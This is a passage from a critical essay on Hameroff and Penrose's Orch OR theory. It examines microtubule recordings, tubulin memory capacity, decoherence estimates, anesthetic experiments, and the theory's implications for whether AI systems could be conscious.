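Hameroff goes further and calls the variation "non-computable". But if a neuron departs from one set of equations, it follows only that those equations are incomplete. The cooperative-channel model reproduces the variation and runs on an ordinary computer. Even if every existing model failed, a better one might succeed. No set of recordings could prove non-computability by itself, because a program can produce any finite list of voltages if the list is stored in it. Hameroff would need a reason beyond variation in the threshold to think that no algorithm could generate the pattern.

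Hameroff also cites a 2008 experiment to argue that this variation is not noise. Yaron-Jakoubovitch and colleagues put two electrodes 50 micrometers apart in the same layer V neuron. By his account, the noise at the two points was highly correlated, and he suggests that the cytoskeleton was the common source. But the two points belong to one electrically connected cell, so a voltage fluctuation at one will spread to the other anyway.

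### Recordings from filaments

Hameroff's argument depends most on recordings by Anirban Bandyopadhyay's group in Tsukuba, Japan, because they are his only direct evidence that filaments influence firing. In 2021 Pushpendra Singh, Bandyopadhyay and others put arrays of very fine probes into cultured neurons from the hippocampus, a brain region important for memory.

*The century-old picture of a nerve spike is wrong* (Ghosh, Singh and colleagues, 2022) describes the probe as a platinum needle sharpened to an atomic point and coated in glass, then gold. The gold picks up kilohertz signals from the membrane, while the platinum picks up megahertz and gigahertz signals, which the group attributes to filaments. To identify the structure the probe is touching, the researchers look for the frequencies at which that structure transmits an electromagnetic signal most strongly. The method therefore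 assumes that each structure has a recognizable set of frequencies, even in a crowded living cell.

An axon often divides into branches, and a spike may travel down some of them but not others. In Hameroff's summary of the 2021 result, a branch fired when its fast oscillations correlated with those in the dendrites and cell body, regardless of the membrane voltage. Sometimes the branch's oscillations correlated with those in a different neuron. He concludes that microtubules "causally regulate" firing and suggests electric fields or quantum entanglement as the link between neurons.

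A correlation of this kind does not show which event causes the other. A spike changes voltages and ion concentrations along its whole path, so the oscillations may match because the same spike reached both places. Neurons growing together in a dish also form synapses, which can make their activity correlate without any signal between filaments.

The group's better argument is about timing. *Cytoskeletal Filaments Deep Inside a Neuron Are not Silent* (2021) reports that filaments transmit signals about 200 microseconds before a spike starts. The filaments would have to signal first to cause the spike, but signaling first doesn't show that they cause it. A spike recorded in the cell body began earlier in the axon, and the membrane's voltage rises before it reaches the level the experimenter counts as the start. The lead is short enough that the filament signal could be an early effect of the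 same membrane events.

To show control, researchers would have to change the filaments alone and see the firing change. The group used an antenna to send electromagnetic signals at chosen frequencies, and reports that inhibiting the core of filaments this way, or the mesh of actin and spectrin under the membrane, affects the rate of spikes. But the group also notes in the same paper that electromagnetic radiation, heat and changes in the surrounding electric field can all start or stop a neuron's firing. A change in firing therefore doesn't show that the signal acted through the filaments. For a control without filaments, the researchers say they dissolved them with "neurofaschin". This is presumably neurofascin, a protein that helps cells stick together and isn't a standard way to dissolve microtubules. They also removed most of the liquid around the cells before exposing them to the signals,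 and they describe their map of which signal came from which structure as an approximation.

Even in the group's own account, microtubules work with other structures. The group proposes that bundles of microtubules and other filaments pass energy to the mesh, which forms two rings of electric field just under the membrane, and that the ion channels between the rings then open together. If this is right, the mesh and the other filaments could be as important as tubulin.

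The paper's abstract acknowledges that a neuron's membrane can generate and transmit a spike by itself, even with the filaments dissolved. It cites experiments from the early 1960s in which Baker, Hodgkin and Shaw replaced the contents of squid giant axons with artificial solutions. Ghosh and colleagues also accept that the membrane can fire without filaments, but they claim that filaments set the gaps between spikes. They argue that a neuron needs about 20 minutes to change its density of ion channels, which is far too long to adjust gaps of a few milliseconds. But a neuron can change its timing without new channels, because its existing ones open, close and become temporarily unavailable within milliseconds, as the work on variable thresholds shows.

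The resonances in isolated microtubules that Hameroff cites as support were reported by the same group that made the neuron recordings, so they are not an independent check. He also cites a separate group, Cantero and colleagues, who measured electrical oscillations of around 100 hertz in sheets of microtubules. Their result makes it more plausible that microtubules have electrical rhythms of their own, but it doesn't show that these rhythms affect when a neuron fires.

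### Memory in tubulin

How memories outlast the proteins at synapses is a puzzle, and Hameroff gives two reasons why microtubules in dendrites might store them more safely. First, a dividing cell takes its microtubules apart, which would scramble any pattern stored in them, but neurons don't divide. Second, caps on the ends of dendritic microtubules stop them from growing at one end while they shrink at the other.

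He greatly overstates how much they could hold. By his count, a tubulin can be in at least 22 states, made up of 17 genetic variants, four kinds of chemical modification, and phosphorylation (the attachment of a phosphate group). He turns this into 10²² states per tubulin and gives the capacity of a neuron with 10⁸ tubulins as 10⁸ raised to the power of 10²². The correct number of patterns is the number of states raised to the power of the number of tubulins, or 22^(10⁸). To get the capacity in bits, one takes the logarithm to base 2:

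10⁸ × log₂ 22 ≈ 4.5 × 10⁸ bits, or about 56 megabytes

Fifty-six megabytes is still a lot for one cell. Hameroff assumes about a thousand synapses per neuron, and at a few bits each, they would hold only a few thousand bits. But a neuron can store 56 megabytes only if it can set every tubulin to any of its 22 states and later read the result. It can't do this with the 17 genetic variants, because a tubulin's variant is fixed when the cell makes it. If a neuron could switch only phosphorylation, each tubulin would store one bit and the total would fall to 12.5 megabytes.

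In Hameroff's theory, the enzyme CaMKII writes memory into microtubules by phosphorylating them. He suggests that the resulting pattern is read when it alters the microtubule's vibrations and, through them, the neuron's firing. This proposal is open to all the same doubts as the filament recordings. He also mentions a better-established effect, in which tau, a protein that attaches to microtubules, can direct the motor proteins that carry supplies to synapses. Marks on microtubules could therefore influence memory by helping to change synapses, but the memory itself could still be stored in the synapses.

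Neurons make and break down tubulin like any other protein. Studies that label newly made proteins in rodents have found that the brain replaces most of its proteins within weeks. Tubulins in a capped microtubule may last longer than most, but to store a lifelong memory they would have to survive for decades, or the cell would have to copy each one's state onto its replacement. Phosphate groups are even less permanent, because cells have enzymes that remove them.

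Synapses may also be able to store memories for longer than their molecules last. In 2024 a team including Todd Sacktor and André Fenton studied PKMzeta, an enzyme that keeps synapses strong, and KIBRA, a protein that anchors it at synapses that have been active. When the researchers gave mice drugs that keep the two proteins apart, the mice lost established memories, including one that was a month old. By then the original PKMzeta molecules should have been gone. The drugs did not have this effect in mice that lacked PKMzeta and relied on other enzymes, so they were not damaging memory in general. The team concluded that the partnership between the two proteins can persist as new molecules replace old ones.

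If synapses can keep information while their proteins are replaced, short-lived proteins are no longer a reason to look for memory elsewhere, although a month in a mouse is much shorter than a human lifetime and other mechanisms may also be needed. Tubulins might pass on their states in a similar way, but Hameroff would then need evidence of a copying mechanism. He would also lose the durability that made microtubules attractive.

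## What the argument implies for artificial neural networks

In the 2022 paper, Hameroff writes that artificial neural networks can compute and "in principle account for some cognitive brain functions". He thinks a brain that only computed could handle what Chalmers calls the "easy problems", such as telling stimuli apart, integrating information and controlling movement. But he denies that such a brain, or a machine built on the same principle, would experience anything.

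### Counting operations

Hameroff's dispute with AI researchers began over a number. In Hunt's interview *Stuart Hameroff on Pleasure, Evolution, Microtubules and Consciousness*, recorded in April 2025, he recalls that Ray Kurzweil, Hans Moravec and others estimated the brain's computing power from its synapses and took the result as the target for machines:

10¹¹ neurons × 10³ synapses each × 10² signals a second = 10¹⁶ operations a second

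Hameroff told them that a single neuron does that much:

10⁹ tubulins × 10⁷ oscillations a second = 10¹⁶ operations a second

With 10¹¹ neurons, Hameroff's total for the brain is 10²⁷ operations a second, based on the top of his range of 10⁷ to 10⁹ tubulins per cell. Wiest and Puniani (2025), who defend Orch OR in *Conscious active inference II*, assume only about 10⁷ tubulins per neuron, which would lower the total to 10²⁵, still a billion times the estimate from synapses. An Nvidia H100, a common AI chip, does roughly 10¹⁵ simple operations a second. If one signal at a synapse equals one operation on a chip, which is a very rough assumption, it would take ten of these chips to match the synapse estimate and a trillion to match 10²⁷.

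But an operation requires a component to set its next state according to its inputs, and an oscillation alone doesn't do this. A computer's clock, for example, ticks billions of times a second without calculating anything. In the 1990 simulation of linked microtubules, the oscillations served as a clock that set when the tubulins updated, while a separate rule determined their new states. Hameroff's total therefore assumes that every tubulin makes a useful update at every oscillation, but he cites no measurement of such an update in a living neuron.

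Energy is a further problem. Erasing one bit of information at body temperature releases at least 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules of heat, a limit that the physicist Rolf Landauer derived in 1961. If each of the 10²⁷ operations a second erased a bit, the brain would give off at least three million watts. It runs on about 20 watts, enough for at most 7 × 10²¹ such operations a second. Operations that erase nothing, such as those used in quantum computers, can avoid this limit, but Hameroff's estimate is for tubulins that switch between two ordinary states, and a tubulin that overwrites its old state generally erases information.

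### What each claim would mean for AI

If neurons are merely more complex than the usual models, AI researchers who want to copy a brain need larger networks. The artificial networks that imitated a simulated pyramidal neuron needed five to eight layers, but they were still ordinary programs. Researchers who only want a capable machine do not need to copy neurons.

If microtubules compute, copying a brain would take far more computing power, perhaps an impossible amount. The task would still be computational, since tubulins that switch according to the states of their neighbors follow an algorithm. Hameroff and his colleagues ran such an algorithm in 1990.

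Quantum computing in microtubules would not change this conclusion either. With unlimited time and memory, an ordinary computer could solve any problem that a standard quantum computer can, because it can simulate the quantum computer by keeping track of a number for every combination of its bits. With 300 quantum bits, this simulation is infeasible in practice because there are 2³⁰⁰ combinations, more than the number of atoms in the visible universe.

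Only Penrose's addition, a collapse whose outcome no algorithm can produce, sets a limit that faster computers can't overcome. It combines the idea that collapse produces experience with the idea that its outcome is non-computable. If only the first idea is true, a digital computer might do everything a person does without feeling anything.

### Superposition in a warm brain

Orch OR needs superpositions that last until gravity collapses them, but the surroundings usually destroy them much sooner through decoherence, in which each stray particle that bounces off an object carries away information about where the object is. Tegmark (1999), in *The Importance of Quantum Decoherence in Brain Processes*, calculated how quickly decoherence would occur in the brain. A neuron that was both firing and not firing would have about a million sodium ions on both sides of its membrane at once, and that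 state would last about 10⁻²⁰ seconds. He obtained 10⁻¹³ seconds for electrical disturbances traveling along microtubules. The brain processes relevant to thought take a thousandth to a tenth of a second, so he concluded that nothing was fundamentally wrong with simulating the brain as a classical neural network.

Hagan, Hameroff and Tuszyński, in *Quantum Computation in Brain Microtubules?*, agreed about firing neurons but replied that Tegmark had analyzed the wrong model of microtubules. His formula was

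τ ≈ 4πε₀a³√(mkT) / (Nq²s)

where τ is the decoherence time, a the distance to a nearby ion, m the ion's mass, T the temperature and N the number of charges in the superposition. The constants ε₀, k and q are the permittivity of empty space, Boltzmann's constant and the charge of an electron. The dispute was mainly about s, the distance between the superposed positions. Tegmark used 24 nanometers, the width of a microtubule. Orch OR requires atomic nuclei to separate only by about their own width, which is some ten million times less. Because s is in the denominator, this change alone lengthens τ to about 10⁻⁶ seconds. Hagan and his co-authors also replaced tubulin's net charge with its dipole, a separation of positive and negative charge, and corrected for the surrounding material. They arrived at 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ seconds, and suggested that ordered water around the microtubules might extend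 this to a tenth of a second.

Hagan, Hameroff and Tuszynski were right that the distance Tegmark used does not fit Orch OR, but their own figure is also shaky. They point out that his formula wrongly makes superpositions last longer as the temperature rises, yet their corrected formula keeps the same dependence on temperature.

Hameroff and Penrose first proposed a conscious moment every 25 milliseconds, which required about 2 × 10¹⁰ tubulins. Hameroff told Hunt that 25 milliseconds was a long time to avoid decoherence, so they moved to ten million events a second, each lasting 10⁻⁷ seconds. The corrected decoherence time is long enough for that, but a faster collapse needs more mass, so the theory now requires 10¹⁵ to 10¹⁶ tubulins in a single superposition. At a billion tubulins per neuron, that means at least a million neurons, and larger superpositions generally decohere faster. In *Quantum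 Models of Mind*, Pinguelli Rosa and Faber found the Hameroff-Penrose model incompatible with decoherence, although they disagreed with Tegmark's claim that decoherence rules out every quantum theory of the brain.

More recent experiments have found quantum effects in microtubules at room temperature. Wiest and Puniani call one of them, superradiance, "decisive". In superradiance, many molecules that have absorbed ultraviolet light release it together, and the effect grows stronger in larger microtubule structures. Another experiment, described in *Self-referential processing as the biological switch between classical and quantum functioning*, measured how far absorbed light energy travels within a microtubule. The energy traveled 6.6 nanometers, and two anesthetics shortened the distance to 5.6 and 5.8. These results weaken the claim that a warm protein can't support any quantum effect.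 But 6.6 nanometers is less than the length of one tubulin, and passing on light energy doesn't put a molecule's mass in two places at once. Ma and Wang (2026), in *Quantum theories of consciousness*, note that most of the evidence comes from outside the living brain and still needs independent confirmation.

Supporters also cite brain scans in which Christian Kerskens and David López Pérez detected a faint signal timed to the heartbeat. The two researchers attributed the signal to entanglement, a quantum link between particles, and reported that it appeared in people who were awake and faded in sleep. Another researcher, Warren, objected that blood flow and the pulsing of the brain could produce a similar signal. Ma and Wang found no published study that had independently replicated the result.

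### What anesthetics show

The best experimental evidence that microtubules matter to consciousness comes from rats. In *Microtubule-Stabilizer Epothilone B Delays Anesthetic-Induced Unconsciousness in Rats* (2024), Khan, Huang and colleagues gave eight male rats a cancer drug that stabilizes microtubules. Before and after treatment, they exposed the rats to the anesthetic isoflurane and timed how long each took to stop righting itself when turned on its back. After the drug, seven of the eight rats took longer, and the average increase across all eight was 69 seconds (p = 0.0016). The people timing the rats did not know which injections contained the drug.

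The order of the sessions weakens this result. Every rat had all its undrugged sessions first, and rats can develop a tolerance to isoflurane. Khan and colleagues estimated that tolerance could explain up to 40 of the 69 seconds, and considered even that figure generous. Four older rats that never received the drug also slowed by 69 seconds, though over about 70 days, and no undrugged group followed the main group's schedule. A few very slow sessions also raised the average considerably. Without eight outliers, the difference was still statistically significant, but its 95 percent confidence interval ran from 13 to 43 seconds, so a tolerance effect of 40 seconds could account for nearly all of it. According to Ma and Wang, other researchers have since broadly replicated the finding in mice with different microtubule drugs, which makes a real effect more likely.

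Even if microtubules do play a role in anesthesia, the mechanism need not be quantum. Khan and colleagues accept that an anesthetic could interfere with the transport of supplies along microtubules and so weaken signals between neurons. In *In vivo changes in zebrafish anesthetic sensitivity*, Dubey, Datta and colleagues (2024) found that fish lacking a motor protein that carries mitochondria along microtubules were more sensitive to two anesthetics, propofol and etomidate. Isoflurane also has targets outside microtubules, including a calcium channel identified in *Isoflurane activates the type 1 ryanodine receptor to induce anesthesia in mice*.

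Michael Wiest, the senior author of the rat study, gives the fullest defense of the quantum interpretation in *A quantum microtubule substrate of consciousness is experimentally supported* (2025). He argues that anesthetics probably share one main target, because their doses add up. Half a dose of isoflurane and half a dose of cyclopropane together work as a full dose, although the two gases affect a major membrane receptor very differently. He also cites a chemical model in which binding to tubulin predicts the potency of several anesthetics. On transport, he replies that isoflurane seems to weaken synapses through other proteins. These are reasons to take tubulin seriously as a target, but they don't show that it holds a superposition. Wiest adds that the same gases stop movement in plants and single cells, which he takes as a sign that consciousness developed from something older. It could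 equally mean that anesthetics disrupt basic functions of cells in general.

Wiest also argues against conscious computers without relying on non-computability. A person experiences a red, round apple as one thing. Wiest says that in classical physics any large object is only a collection of parts that act on their neighbors, and a tornado does nothing beyond what its air molecules do. But an entangled quantum state is physically a single whole, so he thinks only such a state could be a unified experience. If he is right, a digital computer can't have one, however well it performs. His argument assumes that an experience felt as a whole needs a physical basis that can't be divided into parts. Someone who thinks the unity lies in how the brain combines and uses information has no reason to accept that assumption.

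### Silicon and zombies

"I doubt silicon can ever be conscious because you need quantum stuff," Hameroff told Hunt. He is more hopeful about quantum computers built from organic molecules, which Bandyopadhyay is trying to develop, and says such a machine could "maybe" be conscious. He argues that the crucial material is organic carbon, whose ring-shaped molecules have the electron clouds his theory relies on.

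This preference for carbon does not follow from Penrose's formula, which depends only on mass and its displacement. Silicon has mass too, and physicists already make quantum bits out of it. The theory does exclude digital logic, which engineers design to calculate without using superpositions. But a silicon machine that kept enough mass in an orchestrated superposition should meet the theory's standard for consciousness, and Hameroff would need a further reason to exclude it.

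In the same interview Hameroff took back part of the 2022 paper, where he had described "zombies", beings without feelings or inner life, as having normal membrane and synaptic activity but no quantum events in their microtubules. Since then his work on the origin of life has persuaded him that feelings came first and drove the earliest organisms to act. He now thinks zombies are impossible, because a being without feelings would have no motivation to behave as people do.

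The zombies in Chalmers's thought experiment are physically identical to people. Hameroff's zombies lack something physical that people have, so he is asking whether a different mechanism could produce the same behavior without feeling. Language models converse, plan and argue in humanlike ways. He expects them to pass versions of the Turing test, in which a judge tries to tell a machine from a person by its answers, but he says that passing would not make them conscious. If humanlike behavior is possible without feeling, he loses his reason for rejecting zombies, and if it isn't, he should worry that the models feel something.

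Hameroff could reply that the models' motivation comes from the people who wrote their training text and set their goals. He touches on this when he says that zombies might be programmed, though he thinks that "seems like a lot of trouble". The reply is reasonable, but it limits his claim to how humanlike behavior first arose. Feelings may have been necessary for that behavior to evolve but unnecessary for a machine that copies it.

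### Insight without experience

Hameroff also writes that an algorithmic brain is "robot-like", "seeming to preclude insight, creativity and free will". AI has made this claim much harder to defend for insight and creativity, at least as far as other people can judge them. In July 2025 a Google DeepMind model and an OpenAI model each achieved a gold-medal score on the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best secondary-school students, by solving five of the six problems and writing out the proofs in ordinary language. The problems had known solutions, but they were new to the models, and a student who solved five of them would get credit for insight. AI has also found new mathematics. In the same year AlphaEvolve, another Google DeepMind system, found a way to multiply two four-by-four matrices (grids) of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, one fewer than the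 method derived from Volker Strassen's 1969 work.

These Olympiad results show that a program can do difficult mathematics without the ability Penrose attributes to people, which is to see the truth of statements that a formal system can't prove. They don't test whether people have that ability, so they don't refute his argument from Gödel. Penrose would have to find a task that people can do and algorithms can't, and his argument relied on mathematics to provide one.

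The results also don't show whether the systems that produced them have experiences, because a proof can be correct whether or not finding it felt like anything. Hameroff could say that by insight he means the feeling of understanding. But then his claim that algorithms lack insight only repeats his claim that they lack consciousness, and can't be evidence for it.

### Replies from Chalmers and Seth

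Hameroff told Hunt that Chalmers had "gone over" to the side of AI and seemed to have forgotten the hard problem. But Chalmers defended the possibility of conscious machines in the same works that made the hard problem famous. In *Facing Up to the Problem of Consciousness* (1995), he proposed that systems with "the same fine-grained functional organization" have "qualitatively identical experiences". On this view, a system's experience depends on how its parts affect one another, whatever they are made of. This is a form of functionalism, though Chalmers does not claim that organization explains why experience exists. He thinks a basic law of nature connects organization to experience.

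Chalmers imagines replacing a person's neurons one at a time with silicon chips that respond to every input exactly as the neurons did. The person would behave the same throughout and keep insisting that colors looked as bright as ever. If silicon could not support experience, their experience would have to fade or suddenly vanish at some point without their noticing. Chalmers finds this so implausible that he concludes the experience would remain.

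Chalmers's argument works only if such chips are possible. If microtubules influence when a neuron fires, a chip that copies only the membrane will sometimes fire at the wrong time. A finer simulation that includes the microtubules would fix this unless their influence is non-computable. The evidence that it is non-computable is very weak, since the variable firing thresholds that Hameroff cites have ordinary explanations. Even if the finer simulation works, Chalmers's conclusion rests on a judgment about what is plausible, and no experiment has tested it.

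In *The Mythology of Conscious AI*, an essay from January 2026, the neuroscientist Anil Seth doubts on biological grounds that AI can be conscious. He suspects that consciousness depends on being alive, and in particular on how a brain regulates the body that keeps it going. A living neuron has to maintain itself while it signals, so its activity can't be separated from its material the way a program can from the computer it runs on. A simulation of digestion does not digest anything, and on this view a simulated brain might not feel anything either. Seth shares Hameroff's conviction that neurons are living cells rather than switches, but his position doesn't require superposition in microtubules or a limit on what algorithms can do. He has yet to show which features of life matter for experience and why a machine could not have them.
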